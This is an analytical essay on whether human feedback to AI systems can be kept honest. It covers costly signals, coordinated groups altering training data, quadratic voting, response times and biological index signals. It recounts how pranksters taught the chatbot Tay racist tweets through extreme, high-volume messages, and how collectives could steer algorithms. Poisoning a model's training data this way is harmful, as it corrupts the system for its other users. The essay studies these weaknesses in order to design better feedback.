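If everyone's choice is like a fair coin toss, the vote is likely to be close even with thousands of people. If one dish is known to have a slight advantage, a tie is much less likely. In practice few people know how others will choose, so a cost of 0.5 for a false demonstration may well deter lone liars in a pool of a few thousand.

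*Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) uses the same balance to design voting rules for people who have only a rough idea of how others will vote. Under the main rule, the amount a voter gains by lying shrinks faster than 1/n² as the number of voters, n, grows. With a small probability, the system instead uses a second rule, under which a voter who lies loses at least an amount proportional to 1/n. The probability of using the second rule can therefore shrink as n grows and still make honesty the better choice.

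Feature matching also makes it harder for a single person to lie. If 99 people make curries with 2 chillies each, Ben would need to put 402 chillies in his own to raise the average to 6.

### Coordinated groups

People who lack influence individually can regain it by acting as a group. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of systems whose predictions change people's behaviour, describes how gig workers and other users could steer an algorithm by altering their data together, and how their influence grows with their share of the population. In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) developed ways for a group to estimate its effect before it acts, partly because altering data may be risky for its members. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) derives limits on the success of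 several groups acting at once, which depend on the groups' sizes and how compatible their goals are.

Suppose soup leads pasta by 1,000 votes, and 1,001 curry lovers agree to cook pasta. Each of them loses 0.5 that night and gains 300 over the next 1,000 dinners. That loss would easily deter one of them acting alone, but it is trivial compared with what each gains when they act together.

But the cost makes the agreement harder to keep, although none of these works on collective action tests this. If 1,200 people have joined, any one of them can cook curry after all, save 0.5 and still get the benefit. If enough of them do this, the campaign fails. A campaign to give false star ratings doesn't have this weakness, because a member who secretly rates honestly saves no effort. Demonstrations with consequences may therefore protect a system best against large groups whose members don't know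 or trust one another.

### Demonstrations made only for training

The protection disappears if the developer pays Ben to cook a curry on camera and then throws it away. Ben can use 10 chillies without suffering, and β is zero. If he wants to be hired again, he has a reason to please the developer, as the annotators with an answer key did, but no reason to show his own taste.

Many people who provide demonstrations for AI systems have little personal stake in what they demonstrate. When a developer pays a writer to compose an example answer about a medical problem, the writer usually doesn't have the problem and won't act on the answer. By contrast, when an assistant learns from the emails people send to their own clients, the senders' choices matter to them. Someone who wrote in an unnaturally blunt style to influence the assistant might lose a client.

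Incentives to take part don't restore the missing consequences by themselves. *RoboCrowd* (2024), a project that crowdsourced robot demonstrations, treats an incentive as aligned if it changes people's actions in a way that benefits both them and the data collector. The project measured the number, length and quality of the demonstrations and how well a robot learned from them. Those measures are sensible if everyone agrees on what the robot should do, but they would not reveal whether a skilled demonstrator had shown a preference they don't hold. A fixed fee for each demonstration would also reward true and false ones equally.

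### What went wrong with Tay

In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In less than a day, a group of pranksters had taught it to tweet racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues use Tay as a real example of people manipulating a system they knew they were training. Microsoft mainly wanted Tay to imitate a normal person, while users wanted entertainment, and the pranksters wanted a more offensive kind than other users did. They succeeded by making their messages extreme and sending a lot of them.

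Fickinger and colleagues argue that the problem would not have occurred if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, because writing something racist there has serious consequences. This is plausible, but an employee may be disciplined for racist remarks whether they are sincere or a joke, whereas Ben loses by adding too many chillies to his curry only if he doesn't really like them. The threat of discipline would therefore make the training data more acceptable without necessarily making it more honest. It would also discourage employees from expressing sincere views that their employer dislikes.

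Some pranksters may not have been misreporting their preferences. If they enjoyed offensive tweets, their messages were honest demonstrations of what they wanted, and giving more weight to the direct results would have strengthened their reason to post. Consequences for the sender also do little to prevent high volumes of messages when each one is fun to write. A limit on how much any one account could influence Tay would have addressed the volume problem more directly.

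### What honest choices leave out

A truthful demonstration may reveal only a person's favourite option. Fickinger and colleagues give an example with two people and three options, which could again be dishes.

| | Curry | Pasta | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Ana | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Pasta is best for the pair, but neither cooks it if both are honest. The robot sees one person cook curry and the other cook soup, so it has no evidence that pasta would be a good compromise. If it keeps choosing between the two dishes it has seen, the pair loses 0.2 at every dinner, or 200 over 1,000 dinners. Watching Ben and Ana for longer doesn't help, since they keep cooking the same things. If the robot served only one person, it would only need to know that person's favourite.

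To learn more, the robot can control when people receive a reward. In the mechanism that Fickinger and colleagues propose, each person picks an option in every round, but the robot carries it out only if that person hasn't picked it before. Ben asks for his favourite, curry, in the first round because people in the model would rather have a reward sooner than later. He would get nothing by asking for curry again, so he moves on to pasta and then soup. The order of his choices reveals his full ranking.

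The robot gives each person's first choice a score of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. After each round, it has a small chance of stopping and selecting an option completely at random. This chance is set so that the process has a 50% probability of ending this way before everyone has finished. If it doesn't stop early, the robot draws an option with a probability proportional to its total score.

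Ranking honestly also gives people the best odds in this final draw if everyone works through all the options. Each person then has the same set of scores to give out and does best by giving the highest scores to the options they like most. The draw is equivalent to choosing a person at random and then using a lottery to pick from their ranking, a procedure that Gibbard's theorems allow. Honesty in the final draw therefore doesn't depend on β.

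Fickinger and colleagues measure the mechanism's performance by its distortion, which is the highest total reward available divided by the average total it achieves, in the worst case. Leaving out a constant, the distortion is at most

√(m × log m)

where m is the number of options. Going from 100 options to 10,000 makes this limit about 14 times as large, so the guarantee is weak for a system with many possible behaviours.

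The mechanism doesn't reliably find the compromise even with three dishes. Curry and soup each receive a score of 1 + 1/3 from Ben and Ana, while pasta receives 1/2 + 1/2. Including the random stops, the robot selects pasta only about 30% of the time, and the average total reward is 0.66 instead of 0.8. That is only slightly better than the 0.6 it would get by choosing between the two favourites.

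Rankings, like comparisons, leave out how much each option matters to people. If Ben valued the dishes at 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and Ana valued them in reverse, their rankings would be the same as before, but pasta would be worth only 0.2 to the pair, while curry and soup would each be worth 0.9. The mechanism would treat this case and the earlier one alike.

### Do people pay to mislead an AI?

Experiments have shown that people will give up money to influence what an AI learns. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. The analysis covered 213 participants, who each responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6. The researchers told about half of them that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session.

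Participants who were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less than the control group did. In a second experiment, with 335 participants, those who were told that only other people would face the AI they trained rejected unfair offers about as often as those training it for themselves, and more often than the control group.

The experiments tested β only weakly, because participants could lose at most 15 cents by rejecting an unfair offer. A larger loss might have deterred them. It is also unclear whether they were misrepresenting anything. They may have sincerely wanted the AI to be fair, even though they would have accepted the same offers if no AI had been learning.

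The results cast doubt on the assumption, used in the calculations about large pools, that people care only about their own reward. In a pool of n people, one person's chance of tipping the outcome may be about 1 in 2n. But if that person also cares about how the system treats everyone else, the outcome's importance to them grows in proportion to n, which roughly offsets the smaller chance of changing it. A direct cost that deters selfish liars in a large pool might therefore not deter someone who believes that a false demonstration will help everybody.

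People don't always calculate what would serve them best. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reports three further experiments in which some participants trained an AI that would respond to proposals, including their own, in a later session. Accepting low offers would have earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers later, but they still rejected unfair ones.

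Training an AI can also change the behaviour it is meant to learn from. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) brought participants back and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before continued to respond as they had during training. The researchers conclude that the new behaviour had become a habit. If so, a developer can't tell which choices were sincere just by comparing those people made during training with those they made afterwards.

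The music experiment by Cen and colleagues provides some evidence that people also give up enjoyment. Participants who expected personal recommendations listened to each song for about 18% less time than those who did not. The researchers interpret this as people sorting through songs quickly to give the algorithm more feedback, even though that meant less time listening to songs they liked. The stakes also seemed to matter, since the prospect of recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes among people who used music services more than once a week, but only 1.5 among less frequent users.

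### Does a larger pool make people more honest?

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) tested how people behave when their choices are a small part of the training data. In each of 30 rounds, a participant chose between two ways of dividing money with a partner. An algorithm then learned from the choices and made a 31st decision, which determined half of the pair's total pay. The table shows how often participants chose the selfish option when it paid them more and their partner less.

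| What the algorithm learned from | Whose pay it decided | Participants choosing | Selfish choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant alone | The participant's own pair | 34 | 66% |
| The participant and one other person | Both people's pairs | 34 | 80% |
| The participant and 99 other people | The participant's own pair | 29 | 80% |
| The participant alone | A different pair | 30 | 69% |

The researchers conclude that people with little influence on the algorithm behaved more selfishly because they felt less responsible, not because their financial incentives had changed. Their selfishness fits the theory, since they had more reason to choose whatever paid them best immediately. But participants who trained an algorithm for a different pair also had no money to gain from its decision, and they were about as generous as those who trained one for themselves.

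The effect was also as large with one other trainer in the pool as with 99, but only about 30 people were choosing in each group, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

Which of these choices was more honest depends on what the developer wants to know. The choices in the pool of 100 may better reflect what people want for themselves when nothing else is at stake, while those of people who trained the algorithm alone may better reflect how they think it should treat others. A large pool can weaken the incentive to manipulate a system but also make the system more selfish than its users would have chosen if they had felt responsible for it.

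None of these experiments varied β while several people with conflicting aims trained the same system, so the thresholds that Fickinger and colleagues derived remain untested on people. Recent theory has mostly addressed other problems. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended assistance games from about ten possible goals to roughly 10⁴⁰⁰, and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a person's preferences to change over time. Both model one person and one assistant who share the same reward, so neither covers people who exaggerate their demonstrations to outweigh someone else's preferences.

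## Does making ratings costly make them truthful?

Making ratings costly changes who gives them, but a flat cost doesn't make anyone more truthful. Like the swimming coach's £20 charge, it is the same whether a person lies or tells the truth. A cost can carry information about preferences if it rises with the strength of a person's claim, or if only people who want something different have a reason to pay it.

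### A fee for every rating

Suppose ten people report how blunt a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the system adopts the mean. Six want 5, but each values a point closer to it at only 10p. Of the other four, three want 8 and one wants 2, and each values a point closer to their preferred level at £5.

If the developer charges 50p per rating, the six stop rating, because none of them could gain even 20p by moving the mean. The table shows what happens when one of the people who want 8 reports 10 instead.

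| | People rating | Mean if everyone is honest | Mean after the exaggeration | Gain to the exaggerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fee | 10 | 5.6 | 5.8 | £1.00 |
| Fee of 50p | 4 | 6.5 | 7.0 | £2.50 |

The fee doesn't reduce the gain from exaggerating, because the person pays 50p whether they report 8 or 10. It even increases the gain, because fewer people give ratings and each person has more influence.

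The fee shows who cares. Moving the honest result from 5.6 to 6.5 is worth about £8.50 in total to the ten people, which is more than the £2 in fees that the remaining four pay. A flat fee can therefore be useful for screening out people who don't feel strongly, but it gives those who still submit ratings no new reason to tell the truth.

### Who takes the trouble to respond

Even a tiny effort stops most people from giving ratings. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used the company's coding assistant over nine weeks. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Nam and colleagues attribute this to a lack of motivation to interrupt work. The developers' ordinary messages, which took no extra effort, showed pleasure or annoyance in about 8% of turns, and most of these remarks were negative.

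Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained any feedback. Much of that feedback was as brief as "wrong". In an experiment with 20 people, they found that an interface designed to make feedback easier to give led to more and better feedback. The experiment was small, but it counts against the idea that extra effort alone would improve quality.

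The few people who respond are atypical. Users of Meta's chatbot have to press and hold a message to leave a heart. Han and colleagues observed that hearts cluster in a few uses, such as emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. A user who got equally good help with a spreadsheet may never think to leave one.

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, say that most people who click rating buttons are either very satisfied or, far more often, very dissatisfied. They cite a filing by their employer, Cisco, about a system that received 34% positive feedback, although a corrected estimate put the share of satisfactory answers at 83%. If that estimate is right, dissatisfied users were about 9.5 times as likely to click as satisfied ones, and the feedback could have been this skewed even if every click was honest.

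A developer can correct for this only by knowing something about who responds. In tests with simulated feedback, Morandi and Viswanathan's method came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the true quality when it used rough information about how response rates differed. Without that information, similar methods missed by 22 to 33 points.

Evidence from online shops suggests that reviews change when writing them takes less effort. *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (2016) compared reviews that customers wrote on their own initiative with reviews they wrote after an email request. The unprompted reviews averaged 3.88 stars, compared with 4.3 for the prompted ones, and were almost twice as long.

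In October 2019, the video game store Steam began prompting players for reviews after about three hours of play. In *Ask More, Hear Less*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used 21.6 million reviews of 315 games to compare reviews by players just above and just below that threshold. After the change, there were 4.25 times as many reviews just above the threshold as just below it, and the jump in the positive share at the threshold grew by 6.6 percentage points. But the added reviews responded only about half as much as unprompted ones to changes in early players' opinions of a game. People who review without a prompt seem more likely to have something new to report, although on Steam the extra volume made up for most of the lost information.

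Some people may also respond because they can change the result. Wu and Huberman (2008), in *Public Discourse in the Web Does Not Exhibit Group Polarization*, note that a new rating x shifts the average m of n earlier ratings by

|x − m| / (n + 1)

If 99 people have given a book an average of 4.5 stars, another five-star rating raises the average by 0.005, while a one-star rating lowers it by 0.035. Someone who disagrees with the average therefore has more reason to make the effort to rate. On the film site IMDB, where people could rate a film with or without writing a comment, commenters gave the top-rated films lower ratings than users did overall, and gave the worst-rated films higher ones.

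These commenters may have been sincere, but the formula suggests that a flat cost could encourage exaggeration. Suppose a reader thinks the book deserves three stars and would write a review only if it moved the average by at least 0.02. An honest review would move it by only 0.015, so the reader can stay silent or exaggerate by giving one or two stars. Wu and Huberman did not test this inference.

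People who volunteer ratings aren't necessarily the most accurate raters, because the effort of rating can deter some of the better judges. In *Incentivizing free riders improves collective intelligence in social dilemmas*, Tchernichovski, Frey and colleagues (2023) had people play an online game in which they could rate ferries for the benefit of other players. Players rated 35% of the time without a reward and 70% of the time when they got a small bonus for each rating, accurate or not. Among players who rated often enough to assess, the ferries' actual performance explained 44% of the variation in ratings from those who responded to the bonus, but only 20% for those who didn't.

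### Making extreme ratings slower

In an earlier experiment, some of the same researchers made extreme ratings take longer to give. Princeton University's *Yelp ratings get better when they cost something* (2019) describes a game in which players collected coins worth one cent each and crossed lakes on ferries that took between 2 and 40 seconds. After each crossing, they had to rate the ferry from 0 to 100 before they could go on. Some players could click any score at once, while others had to push a slider that moved more slowly the further they took it from an average score, which left them less time to collect coins.

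The slider gave more reliable estimates of how good the ferries were, but false ratings took no longer to give than true ones. A player who had waited 40 seconds and a player who was only pretending to be annoyed would spend the same time reporting a zero. The slider probably worked because players with no strong opinion left it near the middle, while those who had a very good or bad crossing thought a more extreme score was worth the time. Players also had little reason to lie, as Princeton University acknowledges, so the experiment is better evidence about accuracy than about honesty.

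### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting also charges more for stronger claims, but it sets the price so that people reveal how much they care. A person can buy any number of votes for or against a proposal, and v votes cost £v². One vote costs £1, two cost £4 and three cost £9.

Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, explain the reasoning for a choice between two options. In slightly different notation, let B be what it is worth to a person to win instead of losing, and let p be how much each vote raises their chance of winning. Buying v votes brings an expected net gain of

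p × B × v − v²

Each extra vote is worth pB, and its cost is about 2v. The person should keep buying until these are equal, which gives

v = p × B / 2

If p is the same for everyone, people buy votes in proportion to how much they care, and the side with more at stake in total wins.

For example, suppose each vote raises the chance of winning by one percentage point. To someone with £400 at stake, a vote is worth £4. The first vote costs £1, the second adds £3 and the third would add £5, so this person buys two. Someone with £1,200 at stake values each vote at £12 and buys six. Two people with £400 each at stake would therefore lose by four votes to six against one person with £1,200 at stake, although they would win under majority rule.

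A fixed price per vote would not work. At £5 each, the person with £400 at stake would buy none, while the person with £1,200 at stake would keep buying as long as each vote raised the chance of winning by a percentage point. Only a squared price makes the cost of one more vote rise in proportion to the number of votes.

Exaggerating now costs money. If the person with £400 at stake bought six votes, they would pay £36 for an expected benefit of £24 and lose £12, whereas buying two votes would gain them a net £4. The person with £1,200 at stake would gain a net £36 from buying six votes. As with the begging chicks, a given signal costs everyone the same, and people choose different signals because they have different amounts to gain.

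### When quadratic voting fails

The derivation assumes that every vote has the same small influence. Lalley and Weyl prove that this is nearly true in large groups whose members are evenly balanced between the two options. As such a group grows, each person has less influence and buys fewer votes. A typical person buys half as many in a group 16 times as large.

When one side has most of the support, people buy so few votes that someone on the other side with extremely strong feelings may find it worthwhile to buy enough to outvote everyone else. Lalley and Weyl call such people extremists. The chance that a group contains one is roughly inversely proportional to the group's size, and the expected loss from bad decisions approaches zero as the group grows.

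The derivation also assumes that people don't collude. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) calls collusion the method's most concerning weakness. Ten votes cost one person £100, but ten people can buy one vote each for a total of £10. An AI user with ten accounts could presumably save money in the same way.

People with different aims can also trade votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) gives an example of two voters who each have 100 tokens and care about different projects. If each voter spends all their tokens on their own project, each project gets 10 votes. If they each split their tokens evenly between the two projects, each project gets about 14. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) points out that secret trading can reduce the cost of votes from quadratic to linear.

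Another objection is that money is worth less to the rich. Lalley and Weyl measure how much people care by what they would pay. If a pound matters a quarter as much to a rich student as to a poor one, and a decision affects their well-being equally, the rich student will buy four times as many votes. In the Pell Grants example, richer students might outvote low-income students who needed the information far more.

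A developer could avoid this by giving everyone the same number of credits instead of charging money. Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, tested credits in a survey of Americans about ten policies. They randomly assigned each person to one of three formats. The simplest asked how strongly people supported or opposed each policy. Another also asked how important the issue was to them. The third gave people 100 credits to buy votes at the quadratic price.

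Participants could then act on their opinions, for example by donating to a gun-control group or writing to a senator about the minimum wage. Compared with the simplest format, quadratic voting most consistently improved identification of who would act. Asking about personal importance also helped.

Exaggerating on one issue uses up credits that a person could have used on others. Ten votes on one policy take all 100 credits, which could otherwise buy five votes on each of four policies. But Cavaillé and colleagues warn that the format takes more thought and that a tight budget may force people to make arbitrary cuts. Two people who use the same number of credits on an issue may also care about it to different degrees, because someone with a mild interest in everything has as many credits as someone the decisions would seriously affect. Equal budgets remove the advantage of wealth, but they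 also hide some differences in what people have at stake.

The survey did not decide any policy, so participants had no reason to vote strategically. In a real decision, they could save credits on issues where they expected to win anyway. None of these works used quadratic voting to train an AI system.

### A click that helps users steer an algorithm

A small cost can also help people whose ordinary behaviour misrepresents what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user as having a deliberate part, which decides whether to start an item, and an impulsive part, which determines how long they continue. The algorithm recommends items to maximise the time users spend, and it updates its estimate of what a user wants after each item.

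In one of Shirali's examples, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose this person listens to the singer for 20 minutes at a time and to calm music for 10. During work, the singer's music is worth 8 to them and calm music is worth 10. Most other users want the singer's music, so the algorithm starts by recommending it.

If the worker always accepts the singer's music, the algorithm keeps recommending it, even with enough data to identify the worker's preference, because the singer's music still brings twice as much listening time as calm music. Calm music becomes the better recommendation only if the worker accepts the singer's music less than half the time. Refusing it outright is the clearest signal, because users who want the singer's music always accept it. A single refusal therefore shows that the worker isn't one of them,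 and the algorithm switches to calm music.

Refusing costs the worker 8 now and gains them 2 on each later item. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much weight they give to the future. Shirali measures this with an effective horizon of 1 / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight of the next item relative to the current one. If γ is 0.8, the horizon is 5. The current item counts as 1 and all later items together count as 4, so the future gain is 4 × 2 = 8, just enough to cover the loss. In general, the critical horizon is

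r_b / (r_b − r_a)

where r_b is the value of the content the user wants and r_a is the value of the tempting content. A user with a longer horizon can steer the algorithm, while a user with a shorter one keeps accepting the tempting content. The more similar the two values are, the longer the horizon has to be. If the singer's music were worth 9.5 instead of 8, the critical horizon would rise from 5 to 20.

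Now suppose the worker can click a button to show disinterest, at a cost of 1 in time and trouble. The table compares the worker's options.

| | Value of the first item | Value of each later item |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept the singer's music | 8 | 8 |
| Refuse it | 0 | 10 |
| Click, and accept it just under half the time | about 3 | 10 |

Because the click shows what the worker wants, they don't have to refuse the singer's music every time. They still have to refuse it about half the time, because otherwise the algorithm would keep recommending it for the extra listening time. The worker now gives up only 5 on the first item instead of 8. Later items need to count as only 2.5 instead of 4 to make up for this, so the critical horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. The click would stop helping if the worker lost 4 by making it, since that would cancel everything they gain by sometimes accepting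 the singer's music.

The click is informative because only users who want different content gain from it. Suppose another user values the singer's music at 10 and calm music at 8. This user would lose 1 by clicking and then get worse recommendations. The worker also loses 1 by clicking but benefits from the algorithm's response.

The prospect of worse recommendations keeps the click honest, rather than the cost of clicking. This is an inference from the model, though, and Shirali presents the click as a costly signal. If the button were free, a false click would still lead to worse recommendations, and the worker's critical horizon would fall further, to 3. In this model, a developer should therefore make the button as easy to use as possible.

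Shirali's results come from a mathematical model, with no data from human users. The model assumes that users know how much they value each kind of content and that the algorithm has full information about how each type of user behaves. A real user may not realise that they would be better off with calm music, or may never learn what the button does.

The model also gives each user their own recommendations. If the clicks trained one shared system, a user who slightly disliked the singer could click every time to keep the music away from everyone. The button would then work like an ordinary thumbs-down, which takes no more effort to give falsely than truthfully.

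## Is any feedback too hard to fake?

Some biologists think that animals cannot fake certain signals, as a person can fake a thumbs-down, because their bodies can produce only accurate ones. If human feedback had an equivalent, developers would not need to make lying costly. The most likely candidates are skilled work, quick choices and bodily reactions. Each reveals something about a person, but someone could probably still use any of them to mislead an AI system.

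### The red deer's roar

The biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper called a signal of this kind an index. The quality that an index signal shows also causes the signal's size or strength, so an animal without the quality is unable to send it. A common example is the roar of a red deer stag, which is supposed to reveal his body size. His throat and mouth act as a tube that amplifies certain frequencies, and a longer tube brings these frequencies closer together. For a simple tube closed at one end, the gap between them is

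speed of sound / (2 × length of the tube)

If sound travels at 350 metres per second, a 0.5-metre tube produces gaps of 350 hertz, and a 0.7-metre tube produces gaps of 250 hertz. A rival can therefore judge a stag's size from his roar, as long as bigger stags have longer throats. Roaring more loudly wouldn't change the gaps.

Penn and Számadó describe an early version of this idea by the biologist Magnus Enquist. He distinguished signals that vary because animals differ in ability from signals that vary because animals make different choices. Most feedback to AI systems varies by choice, since anyone who can tap four stars can also tap five.

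### Why don't small stags sound big?

A physical limit may explain how a roar reveals size, but Számadó and colleagues object that it doesn't explain why cheating never evolved. A small stag with an unusually long throat would sound big. If this helped him and his sons inherited it, long throats should have spread among small stags until the roar no longer revealed size. Perhaps a long throat harms a small stag more than it helps him. If so, a trade-off that differs with size would keep the roar honest, as signalling trade-off theory would predict. Számadó and colleagues add that the supposed physical limits remain untested. We may not even be able to tell whether an animal can't fake a signal or would merely lose by faking it.

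*The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty* (Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry, 2014) offers an evolutionary reason for the limits. Suppose weak males can grow huge antlers but usually die as a result. A weak male who inherits a mechanism that stops his antlers from outgrowing his strength is more likely to survive, so the mechanism will spread. Eventually no weak male can grow huge antlers, and a biologist will find none suffering from them, even though the deaths of earlier males shaped the signal.

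This answers much of the objection. Both groups of biologists now treat the physical link as the mechanism that keeps a signal honest, and use natural selection to explain why that mechanism exists.

*Low-quality birds do not display high-quality signals* reports possible evidence of a signal too hard to fake in house sparrows, the species whose black bibs are a doubtful sign of rank. Males with large bibs have less cysteine, a substance that helps protect the body from chemical damage. High-quality males seemed to come under more chemical stress during the experiment, but low-quality males did not bear the greater burden that the handicap principle predicts. The researchers suggest that low-quality males have evolved a mechanism that stops them from growing oversized bibs, even when their body chemistry would favour it.

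Hormones could provide such a mechanism. *Insulin-like peptide has antagonistic pleiotropic effects on male combat traits* explains that insulin and related hormones make weapon growth depend on nutrition in several species. In the beetle studied, one of these hormones had opposite effects on fighting and survival traits. The same hormone may therefore limit weapon growth in poorly fed males and create a trade-off between fighting and survival.

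### From free cues to costly handicaps

Many signals probably began as cues, which are traits that reveal something without having evolved to do so. For example, if stronger birds fly best with longer tails, tail length reveals strength even if no bird pays attention to it. Once females start to prefer long tails, every male has a reason to grow a longer one. In *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018) worked out how much males would exaggerate their tail length.

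In their model, each male has a tail length that is best for flying, and this length increases by m for each unit of quality. With the units chosen to keep the formula simple, a male's fitness is

exp(quality that females infer) × exp(−(excess length)² / 2)

where excess length is how far his tail exceeds the best length for flying. Suppose a male of fairly high quality already has an excess of g and adds a tiny amount x. Females will think he is better by x / m, which raises his fitness by that proportion. The extra length also lowers his fitness by a proportion of g × x. The two effects balance when g is 1 / m.

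| Increase in best tail length per unit of quality (m) | Excess length | Fitness lost through the excess |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 86% |

The table shows the levels that males approach as their quality rises above the minimum. When m is large, a weak male could pass as a strong one only by growing a tail far too long for him. Strong males therefore need little exaggeration to stand out, and honest signalling is hardly a burden. When m is small, copying a better male is easy, so strong males have to exaggerate much more. In both cases, females can infer each male's quality exactly.

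Biernaskie and colleagues suggest that barn swallows' tails started with a strong link to quality and peacocks' trains with a weak one. They cite evidence that the tail length that is best for a swallow's flight already conveys almost all the information females need. Their account of the peacock's train is more speculative.

Users' behaviour could change in a similar way, although this is an inference. The time someone spends reading a chatbot's answer begins as a cue, because the person is only trying to read. If users learn that the system gives them more of whatever they linger over, they have a reason to linger longer, just as the people who expected personal recommendations had a reason to press "like" more often. In the swallow model, a receiver can correct for exaggeration because males of the same quality all exaggerate equally. Users are unlikely to be so uniform, so their exaggeration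 would probably be harder to correct for.

### Skill can hide a preference

A skilled demonstration is the closest thing in AI feedback to the stag's roar. Someone who knows no Portuguese can't translate a contract into it without help, so a good translation is strong evidence of ability. But a good translator can write in stiff legal language or plain language, depending on what the client wants, so the translation doesn't show which style the translator prefers.

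Skill can make a false demonstration easier. An unskilled writer who wants an assistant to sound more formal may be unable to write a formal enough example, while an expert can exaggerate as much as they like. Lack of skill therefore prevents some lies, but it is least likely to stop experts, whose demonstrations developers value most. Having to live with the result can discourage even an expert from lying, as when a cook has to eat the dinner they make as a demonstration.

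### How quickly people choose

Response times could help show how strong a preference is. People usually decide quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they are almost indifferent. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that the times are nearly free to collect and that recording them doesn't interrupt anyone.

Psychologists often explain the pattern with a drift-diffusion model. A person's leaning towards A or B fluctuates at random but drifts towards the option they prefer, and they choose when it reaches a threshold in either direction. Let v be the speed of the drift, which is higher for a stronger preference. In convenient units, the formulas are

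chance of choosing the preferred option = 1 / (1 + exp(−2v))

average time = tanh(v) / v

where tanh(v) is close to v when v is small and close to 1 when it is large. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward difference of 2v.

| Strength of preference (v) | Chooses the preferred option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55% | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

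Doubling the strength of a weak preference changes people's choices but barely affects how quickly they make them. When a preference is already strong, people's choices are almost certain, so doubling its strength barely changes them but halves the response time. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise found that response times add the most information when preferences are strong.

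Real annotation data have been less encouraging. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that ranks each annotator's choices from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster ones. It compares annotators only with themselves because some are faster at everything. With simulated choices, the method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training using 61% to 83% as much data.

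Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers and four people judged each pair. Response times performed poorly, possibly because annotators also spent time rating the strength of their preferences, judging separate qualities and giving justifications. Agreement among the four annotators was a much better guide. Using it raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points, while using the annotators' own ratings of strength raised it by a statistically insignificant 0.6 points.

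These tests did not cover people trying to fake their speed, but faking it looks easy. An annotator who has decided in advance to reject every blunt answer can click within a second and appear to feel strongly, as would someone who clicks without reading. A person can also make a strong preference look weak just by waiting before they click.

Agreement is harder for one person to fake. One liar among four annotators can break a unanimous verdict but can't create one without the other three. But agreement is a more direct measure of how many people prefer an answer than of how much it matters to them. In the Pell Grants example, the low-income students' urgent need would look like mere disagreement, and giving more weight to unanimous comparisons could make the chatbot serve them even worse.

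### Bodily reactions

People can control the mouse movements and head position that help predict their preferences. A user who knows the system tracks the mouse can rest it on an answer they dislike.

Pulse and pupil size are harder to control directly. They would still have two weaknesses as feedback, based on reasoning about how such measures work rather than on experiments. First, a racing pulse may show excitement but not its cause. The answer might have delighted or offended the reader, or the reader might have just remembered a deadline. Second, people can influence these reactions indirectly. Someone could make an answer seem upsetting by imagining something frightening while reading it.

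People can often influence their bodily reactions by choosing what to pay attention to, whereas a stag can't lengthen his throat this way. Bodily measures may therefore work well for people who aren't trying to influence the system, but become less reliable once people know what it is measuring.

### When writing becomes cheap

A signal that is hard to fake may become easy to fake when technology changes. Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied this in *Making Talk Cheap*, using Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short jobs. Employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, according to the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*. Before language models were common, an application tailored to a job showed that the worker had put some effort into it.

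The data covered about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score how well a large sample of the applications suited the job, on a scale from 0 to 18. The score counted evidence that the worker had read the description and understood the task, and gave less weight to general qualities such as good English. They measured effort by the time between when a worker first clicked on a job and when they submitted the application, which averaged only about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

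In April 2023, the website gave some paying subscribers a tool that could write an application in one click. Employers couldn't see who had used it. The table compares the period before ChatGPT's release with the months from late March to July 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a typical (one standard deviation) rise in score | $26 | $15 |
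| Change in score when time spent doubles, without the website's tool | +0.6 | +0.8 |
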